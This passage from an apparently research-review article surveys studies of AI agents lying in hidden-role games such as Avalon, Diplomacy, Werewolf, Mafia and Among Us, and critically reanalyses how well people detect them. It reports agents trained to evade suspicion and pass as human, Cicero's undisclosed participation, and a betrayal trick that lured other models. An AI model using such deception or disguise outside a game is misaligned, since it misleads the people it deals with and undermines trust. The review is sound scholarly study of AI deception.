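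| What viewers saw | Trust in the speaker (0 to 1) | Statements judged true | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 0.50 | 59.7% | 54.1% |
| Retouched video | 0.48 | 57.6% | 52.2% |
| Avatar | 0.42 | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Only the differences in trust were statistically reliable. Viewers of avatars said they relied less on gaze (17%, compared with 42% for the original videos) and more on how fluently the person spoke (52%, compared with 33%), but they were about as accurate as viewers of the original videos. The experiment could have missed a change of one or two points in accuracy, and the voices and words were still human. Written text removes the voice as well, but in the older research people detected lies about as well from transcripts as from audio.

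### Regular wording

One model's wording may be more regular than that of many different people, which could make its lies easier to detect. If a consistent cue distinguished the model's lies from its true statements with an effect size (d) of 1.0, someone who used it perfectly would be right 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the typical human cue. What people learned about the model in one group would also be useful in every other group that included it.

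But the feature has to distinguish the model's lies from its truths, not just machines from people. In a game that gives the AI agent a random role, players who took machine-like wording as a sign of guilt would suspect an honest agent as much as a deceptive one. Regular wording could also lower accuracy if the model gives all its statements the detail and confidence that people associate with honesty.

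### Distrust of machines

People may also be wary of a speaker because they know it is a machine. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that AI had this advantage only when it was labelled as human. But distrust of a speaker doesn't always extend to what the speaker says. In Navajas Fernández and colleagues' experiment, viewers trusted avatars less but believed them about as often.

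If distrust makes people disbelieve more statements, its effect on accuracy depends on how common lies are. Suppose it raises accuracy on lies from 47% to 57% and lowers accuracy on truths from 61% to 51%. Overall accuracy then stays at 54% when half the statements are lies, falls from 60% to 51% when 5% are lies, and rises from 48% to 56% when 90% are lies. Distrust would help more if it led people to look for evidence.

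When people don't know which members of a group are machines, they may suspect honest humans too. Navajas Fernández and colleagues describe earlier work on the "Replicant Effect", in which people who see a mix of human and AI-generated text begin to doubt whether others are authentic.

### Honest errors that look like lies

*Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true or almost always true. An honest system can therefore make false statements. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies, 100 are honest errors and 850 are true. A perfect fact-checker would find all 150 falsehoods, but if the group treated each one as a lie, 100 of its 150 accusations would be wrong.

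Whether a falsehood benefits the agent is another clue to whether it is a lie. Jones and Bergen describe strategic deception as selective, because the system can give true answers but gives deceptive ones when it has an incentive to. If an agent tells 50 lies and makes 100 honest errors, a third of its falsehoods are lies. If all of the lies but only half of the errors serve its goal, then half of the falsehoods that serve its goal are lies.

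A model's written reasoning can show whether a false statement was a lie or an error. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that researchers can usually label a transcript as deceptive without ambiguity when the model clearly states its intent to deceive. The other members of a group normally see only the agent's messages, so they may mistake an honest error for a lie or, if they are used to chatbots getting things wrong, excuse a lie as another error.

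## 2019 to 2024: the first machine players at human tables

### DeepRole in Avalon

DeepRole, an AI agent that played Avalon with people in 2019, sent no messages and ignored everyone else's. The other players had to use its votes, proposals and the results of its quests to work out which side it was on.

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built it for the five-player game, which has three Good players, including Merlin, and two Evil players, including the Assassin. If three quests succeed, the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for Evil.

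There are 60 ways to deal these roles. DeepRole starts by treating them all as equally likely, then updates their probabilities as the game goes on:

1. For each possible deal, it estimates how likely the players would have been to act as they did if they had those roles. It multiplies the deal's probability by the result.
2. It rules out any deal that contradicts the outcome of a quest. When a quest by two players fails, for example, the 18 deals in which both are Good drop out.

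The first step requires a model of how people with each role behave. DeepRole learned one by playing against itself, using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from poker programs that gradually shifts towards the actions that would have turned out better. Although it never trained on human games, its estimates moved towards the true Evil pair as the game progressed when Serrino and colleagues had it follow games between people from a Good player's position. It did not analyse what people said, so their votes and quests alone revealed their roles to some extent.

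DeepRole then played 2,189 games with people on ProAvalon.com. Everyone knew which players were bots, and the people could chat. The table compares DeepRole's results as the only bot in a game with those of a person in the same seat.

| Fifth player, joining four people | All games won | Won as Good | Won as Evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole (80 games) | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| A person (1,675 games) | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |

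The overall difference of 12 points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Only the Evil games test whether people can detect a deceptive agent, and DeepRole played just 43 of them. Its lead in those games is 8 points with a standard error of about 7, which could easily be chance. People clearly didn't find DeepRole easy to beat, but the result can't show whether they found it harder to detect than a human traitor.

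### Cicero in Diplomacy

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiated with the other six players in private messages. A planning program predicted what everyone would do and chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, then wrote a message to fit those moves. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, didn't match the plan or were bad strategy.

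Bakhtin and colleagues based Cicero's messages on the moves it planned to make, partly to keep it honest. But Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could promise support and then do something else without having lied. The filters were partly meant to keep Cicero from revealing planned attacks, and it is less clear whether to call that silence deception.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people, according to Meta AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

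The researchers didn't tell players that an AI, Cicero, was in their game, although the website mentioned that it took part in AI research. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and that players who knew about it might have treated it differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. The researchers told everyone afterwards.

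SciTechDaily reports that Cicero "passed" as a human with all 82 players. But these players had little reason to look for a machine, and nobody asked them to. The result shows that people don't readily become suspicious on their own, as truth-default theory would predict, but they might have recognised Cicero if they had tried.

### The reassessment of Cicero

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) told players in advance that they would face a bot. Across 24 games, people filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the rest. Players labelled the messages they sent and received, as in Peskov and colleagues' Diplomacy study. Players also entered their planned moves before negotiations began, so the researchers could see whether negotiating changed their plans.

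A program compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. It also counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan.

| | Cicero to a person | Person to person |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 2,276 |
| Recipient thought the message was a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Sender broke a promise about a move | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

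People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke its promises half as often as they did. Its messages drew 1,005 accusations, but the program found only 53 broken promises. Even if players had noticed all 53, about 95% of their accusations would have been about something else.

Some of those other accusations may have been correct. The program looked only at specific moves, so it missed false offers of friendship. It also made false detections, and only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real. Still, to justify so much suspicion, Cicero would have had to deceive people far more often in other ways than through its promises. Players may have distrusted it because they took it for a machine, or they may have mistaken its errors and changes of plan for lies. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

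When people wrote to each other, senders labelled 45 messages as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were in both groups. Recipients therefore caught 11% of the lies and wrongly suspected 7% of the other messages, which gives a d′ of about 0.25. This is almost the same as in the laboratory studies, but marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies, so five correct detections are too few to rule out guessing.

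People also lied more often to Cicero, marking 273 of their messages to it (about 5%) as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero.

They also report that players could reliably identify the bot. They measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of bots a player recognised with the share of the player's "bot" guesses that were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. However, most opponents in these games were copies of Cicero. If the F-score measures how well players picked out Cicero, someone who called every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8. The rise suggests that players learned something during the game, but the final score is weak evidence that they could tell a bot from a person.

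Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. Its conversation seems to have contributed little to these wins. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let some copies talk normally, restricted others to messages about moves, and had others send random messages from old games. Copies using the best of these options gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than copies sending random messages, and that difference could be chance. Copies playing France gained 2.8 more than copies playing Russia. Cicero could therefore win without being particularly good at deception.

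### Deep Wolf

Shibata, Miki and Nakamura (2023), in *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding*, built an agent called Deep Wolf that could only repeat things people had said, using about 100 remarks collected for each role. A language model based on Longformer, with about 140 million parameters, estimated the chance of winning after each possible remark, and Deep Wolf used the one with the highest estimate. The researchers trained the model on only 32 human games, but created more training examples from them by using each player's view and renumbering the players.

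Each game had two villagers, a seer, a werewolf and a "betrayer", who looks like a villager to the seer but wins with the werewolf. Deep Wolf won 29% of its games as the werewolf, while people won 52%. It was also worse than people as the seer (25% vs. 60%), but about equal to them as the betrayer (44% vs. 45%) and as a villager (56% vs. 55%).

Only 11 people took part, and Shibata and colleagues don't report how many games Deep Wolf played in each role. A 29% win rate could mean two wins in seven games. If so, a player with a true win rate of 52% would do that badly or worse about one time in five. The result is therefore very weak evidence that people easily caught a clumsy machine liar.

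### Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agent

The study by Xu and colleagues is much larger. They recruited 160 people and divided 140 of them into 20 teams of seven. Each team played 30 games of Werewolf by text. In ten games the trained agent replaced one person, in another ten a language model without that training did, and in the other ten all seven players were people. The AI was a werewolf in half of its games and on the villagers' side in the other half.

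Both AI players used the language model gpt-3.5-turbo. Xu and colleagues had noticed that such models have predictable habits, even when they reason correctly. When they asked GPT-4 to play rock-paper-scissors, it worked out each time that it should choose at random, and then chose rock too often. To avoid this problem, the trained agent chose its statements in three steps:

1. The language model guessed each player's role and rated the player's reliability from 1 to 10. It treated statements from players rated above 6 as probably true and the rest as probably deceptive.
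2. It wrote a statement, then a second and a third that each followed a different strategy. One might accuse somebody, for example, while another gave nothing away.
3. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, compared the statements with the state of the game and gave each a probability. The agent drew one according to these probabilities.

The untrained version also guessed the roles but wrote only one statement and used it. These are the results with six people at the table, each based on 100 games:

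| Seventh player | Won as a werewolf | Won on the villagers' side |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 67% | 36% |
| Person | 66% | 38% |
| Untrained language model | 54% | 29% |

As a werewolf, the trained agent did as well as a person, even though everyone knew it was an AI that might lie. But each figure comes from only 100 games, so the true difference between agent and person could be as large as about 12 points in either direction. The trained agent led the untrained model by 13 points, nearly twice the standard error of that difference, so the training probably helped.

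The other 20 people each played ten games with six copies of the trained agent. They won 67% of their games as werewolves, and a seventh copy of the agent in the same position won 70%.

The agent made mistakes that attentive players could have used against it. As a werewolf, it sometimes revealed its role by accident. It also contradicted itself, for instance by claiming to be the Doctor on the first day and saying on the second that it had learned nothing at night. Xu and colleagues think the model made these mistakes because it had to reason as a werewolf and then speak as a villager. This fits the theory that lying takes extra effort, at least for a weak model. They say choosing among several statements made such mistakes less common, but they don't report whether human players noticed the ones that remained.

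### Easy to recognise, but still trusted

In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024), eight students each played five games of Werewolf with six players run by the language model GLM-3. One of the AI players served as Sheriff, the player who decides the speaking order and sums up the discussion before the vote.

All eight students said afterwards that the AI players were easy to recognise, because they kept urging others to share information instead of analysing the game. The AI players also made things up. One accused player 6 of staying silent before it was player 6's turn to speak. Player 7, also an AI, complained that someone had accused "player_7 and me".

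The students were giving an opinion in an interview, not taking a test. Each was the only human at the table, so there was no other person to mistake for an AI. A habit that all six AI players share also doesn't help anyone tell which of them are werewolves.

The students recognised the machines but still trusted one of them, the Sheriff. They rated the Sheriff's reliability 34% higher than that of the other players on average. In games played only by language models, the Sheriff's advantage was about 5%. Yet the students switched their vote to match the Sheriff's only about 8% of the time, compared with 13% for the AI players in the all-AI games. Both differences are very uncertain because only eight students took part.

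### What a win rate shows about detection

Most of these studies measured success by counting wins. In Xu and colleagues' games, the villagers won 33% of the time when one werewolf was the trained agent, 46% when one was the untrained model and 34% when both were people. All three figures are far above the 8% that random voting would give if the special roles achieved nothing. The villagers therefore had useful information, but it may have come from the Seer's checks rather than from skill at spotting lies.

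These figures are weak evidence of how often people caught the agent, because it had a human partner and shared the partner's wins even after being voted out. Suppose the villagers voted out the agent on the first day of every game, then voted at random. They would face a final vote among four players, one of them a werewolf, and would win 25% of their games. To win 33%, they would need to find the human partner a third of the time. They would also win about 33% if they had a 57% chance of removing a werewolf in each of the two votes, whether it was the agent or its partner. (Both calculations assume that the Doctor never saves anyone.) The werewolves' 67% win rate could therefore mean that people always caught the agent, or that they caught it only about as often as its partner.

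A werewolf who kills the Seer on an early night can also win without telling a good lie. Xu and colleagues tested their agent with parts removed, in games between AI players. As a werewolf, the full agent won 70% of its games. It won 66% without the trained choice of statements, and 61% without any trained choices, including whom to kill and vote for. More than half of the benefit of training seems to have come from kills and votes, although the differences are small compared with their margins of error.

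Talk matters too, but more for the villagers. When Xu and colleagues silenced their agents on the villagers' side, the villagers' win rate fell from 30% to 6%. A silent Seer has no good way to tell the others what it has learned. DeepRole could play without talking because Avalon's votes and quests provide so much public evidence.

The side that identifies the deceivers can still lose. In Avalon, Good players who have found both Evil players lose if the Assassin picks out Merlin. If Good always completed three quests and the Assassin guessed at random, Good would still lose a third of its games. Shibata and colleagues present a Werewolf game in which the seer discovered that Deep Wolf was the werewolf and announced it. The only other survivors were Deep Wolf and the betrayer. They voted the seer out, and Deep Wolf won.

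A better measure would compare how often villagers vote against the agent on the first day when it is a werewolf with how often they do so when it is on their side. If the figures were 50% and 20%, for example, d′ would be 0.84. If the figures were equal, people would not be detecting its deception. Xu and colleagues' players could see who had voted for whom, so records of their games should include the votes needed for this comparison.

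## 2025 and 2026: language models playing among people

The people who played against Xu and colleagues' Werewolf agent knew which player was the machine, but three experiments published in 2025 hid which players were AI. In one of them, a language model played all the werewolves.

### MaKTO: a whole team of AI werewolves

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model, MaKTO, to play nine-player Werewolf. Three players are werewolves and three are ordinary villagers. The other three are a Seer, a Guard who protects one player each night, and a Witch with one potion to save a victim and one to poison a suspect. The werewolves win by removing either all the ordinary villagers or all three players with special roles.

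The training had two stages:

1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, learned to imitate 17 experienced players, who had written down the reasons for their decisions in 331 games.
2. The model then played with and against other language models. Ye and colleagues labelled its moves and speeches one by one as desirable or unacceptable and adjusted it towards the desirable ones. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the speaker survived the next vote and unacceptable if the group voted the speaker out.

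MaKTO therefore learned to avoid suspicion, although the players it had to fool in training were other models.

Fourteen people who had each played more than 1,000 games then faced MaKTO in 20 games, with people on one side and copies of MaKTO on the other. The copies won seven of their ten games as werewolves and five of ten as villagers. With so few games, the 95% confidence intervals for these win rates are wide, at about 35% to 93% for werewolves and 19% to 81% for villagers.

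The human villagers' three wins in ten games are still more than random voting would produce. If the special roles achieve nothing, the village has to remove a werewolf in each of its first three votes, because after one mistake the werewolves would kill off one kind of villager before a fourth vote. Random votes would succeed in about 3% of games. To win 30%, the villagers would need to be right about 70% of the time in each vote. But with only ten games, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, and the Seer's checks or the Witch's poison may have contributed to the wins. None of the games had people on both sides, so they can't show whether MaKTO was harder to catch than a human werewolf.

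In another 30 games, Ye and colleagues mixed two to seven people with MaKTO and other models and assigned the roles at random. MaKTO won 61.8% of its games, with a margin of 8.3 points, and the people averaged 54%.

Nobody had told the players that AI would take part, but they had to say whether each of the other players was a person or a machine.

| AI player | Correct human-or-AI judgements |
|---|---|
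| GPT-4o | 76.6% |
| Language model with a separately trained decision program | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B after the first stage of training | 53.0% |
| MaKTO | 48.9% |

Most of the disguise seems to come from imitating people, since the first stage alone lowered the figure to 53.0%. Ye and colleagues describe 48.9% as lower than chance and conclude that MaKTO passes this version of the Turing test. That would follow if players also took about half of the people for machines. If they took only 20% of the people for machines, recognising MaKTO 48.9% of the time would mean a d′ of 0.8, which is a fair ability to tell the two apart. The accuracies cover only the AI players, so they don't show how often players took people for machines. The gap between MaKTO and GPT-4o is firmer evidence of disguise, because a general tendency to answer "machine" would raise both figures.

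In each of the ten games where MaKTO played the werewolves, the three werewolves were the only machines. A villager who recognised the machines and guessed this arrangement would have identified all three at once.

People also fooled MaKTO. Ye and colleagues describe a game in which three human werewolves first attacked one of their own, and the AI Witch used up her healing potion to save that player. The rescued werewolf then claimed to be the Seer and gave the Guard and the Witch careful instructions. The real Seer, a copy of MaKTO, had spoken only briefly. The Witch treated this as a sign of guilt, and the village voted out the real Seer. The copies corrected their mistake the next day and went on to win. Human judges also rely too heavily on how much a speaker says, and MaKTO may have learned the habit from people.

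### Why experts voted correctly 77% of the time

Ye and colleagues also kept 51 of the expert players' games out of the training data. In these games, players on the villagers' side voted for a werewolf 76.7% of the time. When models voted from the same positions, GPT-4o chose a werewolf 69.4% of the time and MaKTO 73.8%.

The experts' 76.7% is hard to compare with the results of laboratory studies, where people are right about 54% of the time, because the tasks are very different. After the first night of this game, three of the seven other players a villager can vote for are werewolves, so a random vote is right 43% of the time. The players also have evidence that no laboratory judge gets. The Seer knows the side of everyone they have checked, and the 76.7% includes the Seer's votes. If two players claim to be the Seer, at least one of them is lying. Villagers can also look back at who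 defended a player who later turned out to be a werewolf.

Votes within a game also depend on each other. When a trusted Seer names a werewolf, five other people may vote correctly without detecting anything themselves. The 484 votes in the test therefore provide much less evidence than 484 independent judgements would.

The experts were less impressive when they had to sort everybody into good and bad players. They got 76.1% right, but a villager who called all eight others good at the start would get 63% right. Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.9% as released and 79.3% after the first stage of training, slightly above the experts. A model trained on experienced players' games can therefore judge the evidence in a game about as well as they do. The deceivers in these games were human, so the test doesn't show how well the experts would have voted against AI werewolves.

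### LLMafia: finding the machine in a group chat

Players in most AI versions of Werewolf speak in a fixed order, so a machine never has to decide when to talk. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, removed that convenience. Their players wrote whenever they liked in a shared chat, and one AI agent joined each game. It ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, and worked in a loop:

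1. The model reads the chat and decides whether to send a message or wait. If the agent has sent less than its share of the messages, the prompt encourages it to speak, and if it has sent more, the prompt encourages it to listen.
2. If it decides to speak, a second prompt asks for a short, informal message.
3. The agent waits about one second per word before posting, as if it were typing.

Sixty-four people played 21 games of Mafia, averaging 7.86 players each. They knew that one player was an AI but not which one. After each game they had to name it, and 59.6% of their answers were correct.

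People did well at detecting the agent, although Eckhaus and colleagues say that they "struggle to detect the agent". They were right 59.6% of the time, whereas guessing would be right about 15% of the time, because each person had nearly seven other players to choose from. Under the usual assumptions, that score with seven options corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 0.2 for people judging whether a stranger is lying. With about 140 answers, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points if the answers were independent. The true margin is wider, because people in the same game read the same messages and many took part more than once, but 15% is still far outside it.

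The agent's timing probably didn't reveal that it was a machine. It sent an average of 4.3 messages per daytime discussion, and people sent 4.5. But its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people's, even though it had been told to be brief. A simple statistical classifier separated the agent's messages from people's almost perfectly, with an F-score of 0.98.

The 59.6% is about identifying the agent, not detecting its lies. The agent won about as often as people did, both as a mafioso and as a bystander. But games of this size had two mafiosi, so if the roles were random, the agent would have been a mafioso in only about five of the 21 games, too few to compare its win rate in that role with people's.

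The players were especially likely to vote out whoever had talked most that day. An agent can avoid this source of suspicion by counting messages and sending no more than its share, whether or not it is deceiving the others. People would find this hard to do in a heated discussion.

### GRAIL: an AI that looks for human traitors

Rahimirad and colleagues reversed the roles in their Avalon experiment, with human traitors and AI agents trying to find them. Their agent, GRAIL, leaves most of the detective work to a probability model and uses a language model mainly for conversation. It estimates who is Evil as follows:

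1. A neural network, trained on the records of more than 100,000 games from Avalon websites, estimates how likely each player is to be Evil, given the parties, votes and quest results so far.
2. A network of linked probabilities, called a factor graph, reconciles these estimates with each other and with the rule that exactly two players are Evil.
3. A language model reads the chat and answers whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL adjusts its estimates by a fixed amount, which is small at first and larger in later rounds.

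The agent then approves a party only if it considers every member more likely Good than Evil.

Forty-four students took part in 15 sessions. In each session, two people played Evil, and one person played Good alongside three AI agents. In one session, one person didn't turn up and a fourth agent filled the seat. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The Good side won ten of the 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and four of the 15 with o4-mini (27%). The p-value for this difference is 0.054, and the 95% interval for GRAIL's win rate is about 38% to 88%.

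Rahimirad and colleagues also treated each vote on a party as a prediction of whether the party contained an Evil player. By this measure, GRAIL judged parties better than people did (p = 0.007) and better than o4-mini did (p = 0.010). But votes don't always reflect judgement, because a person may approve a doubtful party to avoid a fifth rejection, which would make Evil win. The participants were also novices, so GRAIL might not have this advantage over the expert Werewolf players who worked with Ye and colleagues.

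Most of GRAIL's skill came from analyzing players' actions. It still won 75% of games against AI opponents with the smallest language model and no adjustment for the chat. DeepRole had already shown that votes and quests can reveal an Avalon player's role. However, the chat improved GRAIL's estimates more against people than against AI agents, so the human traitors must have revealed something in their messages.

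By the last rounds against AI agents, GRAIL was confident and usually right about who was Evil. Against people, it could still tell the two sides apart but remained less confident. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people are better deceivers than language models.

GRAIL's win rates fit that conclusion less well. In sets of 20 games, four copies of GRAIL beat Evil players run by o4-mini 90% of the time and those run by DeepSeek-R1 70% of the time, but won only 45% of games against GPT-4.1 agents using a method called ReCon. With one human teammate, GRAIL won 67% of its games against people, which falls within the range for AI opponents. Rahimirad and colleagues warn that differences between the instructions for Good and Evil agents make a direct comparison difficult. People may be better liars than these agents are on average, but not better than all of them.

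### A language model as the judge

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) concluded the opposite, that language models deceive better than people. They ran 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o, with two mafiosi among ten players, and compared them with 28 games between people collected by Ibraheem and colleagues. They removed any announcement of an eliminated player's role, then had GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, read each game up to the end of a given day and name two suspects. The table gives the share of transcripts in which at least one suspect was a mafioso, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

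| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52.3% (111) | 58.6% (87) |
| Two names picked at random | 37.8% | 40.3% |

GPT-4-Turbo did 6 points worse overall on the AI games than on the human games, but this is weak evidence of better deception. The standard error of the gap would be 7 points even if all 198 transcripts came from different games. They come from only 63 games, most of which appear three or four times, so the real uncertainty is larger. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier and accounts for about 2.5 of the 6 points. On day 4, GPT-4-Turbo did better on the AI games, though only 17 games lasted that long.

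The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's, and the AI players sent nearly four times as many messages. An AI game therefore runs to about 30,000 words and a human game to about 430. The length of the AI transcripts may simply have made them harder for GPT-4-Turbo to follow.

Another problem is that GPT-4-Turbo relied partly on the other players' suspicions. In its explanations, it noted for example that somebody had received votes in several rounds. If GPT-4o villagers accuse the wrong people more often than human villagers do, GPT-4o mafiosi will be harder to find even without lying better than human mafiosi. The GPT-4o mafiosi also had only copies of themselves to blend in with. Among people, a GPT-4o player would at least stand out as a machine, as it usually did in Ye and colleagues' games.

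### Deceivers in games between machines

Other studies of games without human players have found language models to be rather poor deceivers. Several use Among Us, in which most players are crewmates who do tasks around a spaceship and a few are impostors who kill crewmates when nobody is looking. When someone reports a body, the survivors meet, talk and vote on whether to eject a player. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win when there are as many of them as crewmates.

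Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games between agents that used Llama 3.2. The impostors mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers that they could defend later, and rarely told outright lies. They equivocated more under pressure from others, but equivocation was not reliably linked to winning.

The impostors nevertheless won most of the games. The outcome depended heavily on the number of impostors and how often the crew ejected someone, but hardly at all on the amount of talk. An agent can therefore lie with only ordinary skill and still avoid being caught, because its opponents fail to agree on a suspect.

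In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority faces a secret group of fascists, one of whom is Hitler. Each round the players elect a government, which secretly chooses a policy from a few cards, so a fascist can blame a bad policy on the cards drawn. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, found that language models playing fascists often revealed hidden information by accident and could not keep up their deception. The models' games were about 40% shorter than games between people. Asking the models to reason step by step, or giving them a memory, did not help and sometimes made the fascists lose more. The models were weak players in general. Llama 3.1 70B matched expert players' votes only 59.7% of the time, while simple programs that follow fixed rules matched them 86.7% of the time. Some of the models' failures to deceive may therefore have come from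 not understanding the game.

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 21 models played more than 8,700 games of Among Us, and Mirakhor asked the agents at fixed points in each meeting whom they suspected, which made it possible to measure deception separately from winning. When models played against copies of themselves, every model scored below zero for deception. In games between different models, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at detecting impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with its skill at deception (0.22) and more closely with how well it survived (0.47). Among the open-weight models, larger ones were better at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving.

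Studies that use text-only games may underestimate AI deceivers because they leave out what the deceivers do between meetings. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where agents see and move around a three-dimensional world. Their impostors pretended to work on tasks, followed a victim to a quiet spot, and ran away or reported the body themselves after a kill. This behaviour contributed more to the impostors' wins than anything they said in meetings. However, the agents needed a full map with everyone's last known position. In ten games where the impostors had only their own first-person view, they didn't kill anyone.

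A person in such a game would see some of this behaviour directly and might notice, for example, that a player stood at a task without completing it. We can't learn how often people would notice from games played only by machines.

### The 88.4% win rate in So Long Sucker

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) reports an online experiment with So Long Sucker, a four-player game that the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Players capture piles of chips and eliminate one another, and nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. In 605 completed games between one person and three AI opponents, the person won 535 times, or 88.4%, whereas a player with no advantage would win 25%. This result suggests that people easily see through AI deceivers.

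The win rate is precise, with a margin of under 3 points, but it doesn't measure how well people detect deception. So Long Sucker has no hidden roles, and every player knows to expect betrayal. The AI players also mostly targeted each other. When one of them captured a pile and could eliminate an opponent's chips, it chose another AI 86% of the time and the human 14%. Random choice would have picked the human at least a third of the time. The study's explanation for the human wins is this infighting, "not superior deception detection".

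Its headline claim, that AI deception works on other AIs but fails on people, is therefore much stronger than the data support. Gemini 3 Flash had beaten other models by offering to look after their chips in an "alliance bank" and then declaring the bank closed. The phrase came up only seven times in 607 games against people, so hardly anyone had a chance to fall for the trick. Gemini's win rate also dropped from 70% in the longest AI-only games to 3.7% against people. But humans won 88.4% of the games they played, which left the three AI players an average of 3.9% each, so Gemini did about as well as an AI player could be expected to.

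Only about a tenth of the people who opened the game finished it. Of the 2,900 who played at least one turn and then left, 98% did so before anyone had been eliminated, so it is unlikely that many quit after being knocked out, though some may have left because they expected to lose. The win rate was also much the same for new and experienced players. People probably beat these AI teams most of the time, but for reasons other than noticing lies.

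### Do AI werewolves sound different?

If a model's lies had a recognisable style, people could learn it. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for such a style in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 language models. They compared 1,394 speeches by ordinary werewolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out the Seer and other special roles because those players talk about different things whichever side they are on. When they trained programs to separate honest special roles from honest villagers, one was right 90% of the time. A program that appears to detect werewolves may likewise be detecting differences between roles rather than deception.

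The werewolves used more words expressing certainty and also more words expressing uncertainty, but both differences are tiny. After adjusting for the model and the length of the speech, werewolves' speeches had about one more match with the certainty word list per 1,350 words. A randomly chosen werewolf speech has a higher certainty score than a randomly chosen speech from the other side about 52% of the time, which is no better than the typical cue to human lying.

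The largest difference on one measure was in emotional emphasis, but it depended almost entirely on the word *tai* ("too"). A werewolf might say that two matching reports were too much of a coincidence. Readers could easily learn this tell, but it could easily become useless with a new model or in another language.

Human ratings showed more differences between werewolves and other players than word counts did. Three Chinese speakers who knew the game scored 392 of the speeches from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour, without knowing the speakers' roles. They gave werewolves higher scores for explaining themselves at excessive length (by 0.42 points), presenting themselves as fair or reliable (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and using emotional language (0.19). Their scores showed no reliable difference in how often speakers made confident claims with little basis. The raters weren't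 asked to guess who was a werewolf, so we don't know how well they would have done.

Five language models did guess, each judging 480 single speeches, half of them by werewolves, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. They were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best came close to the ceiling of 70% to 75% that Loconte and colleagues suggest for programs that judge human statements. Reading several speeches by one player may help further. Ranking players by emotional emphasis alone placed a random werewolf above a random villager 56% of the time after one speech and 64% after three, although the two figures cover different sets of players.

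Cui and colleagues did not check whether any of the speeches were true, and werewolves and villagers differ in what they know and want as well as in whether they lie. They also did not compare the models with human werewolves, who may over-explain just as much. The result supports a modest version of the idea that a model's regular wording gives it away, since there are differences to learn, but they are mostly in how the speeches are argued rather than in single words.

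### Why the results disagree

Training explains part of the contrast between MaKTO's success and the fascists' clumsy play in Secret Hitler. Bauer used models as released, while MaKTO was trained first on expert play and then to escape votes. When Ye and colleagues tested AI werewolves against GPT-4o villagers, the werewolves led GPT-4o's Witch to poison an innocent player in 32% of games after the first stage of training alone and in 48% after the second. Each figure comes from about 50 games or fewer, so the difference is uncertain, but Xu and colleagues' training also seems to have made their werewolf more successful.

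A game's rules determine how much a deceiver has to say and what evidence the other players have. An impostor in Among Us can win by killing quietly while the crew argues. A werewolf must speak every day in front of people who may have a Seer's report to compare with the speech. In Avalon, failed quests are evidence against a traitor, however well the traitor talks. A model could therefore look like a strong deceiver in one game and a weak one in another, even if it lies equally well in both.

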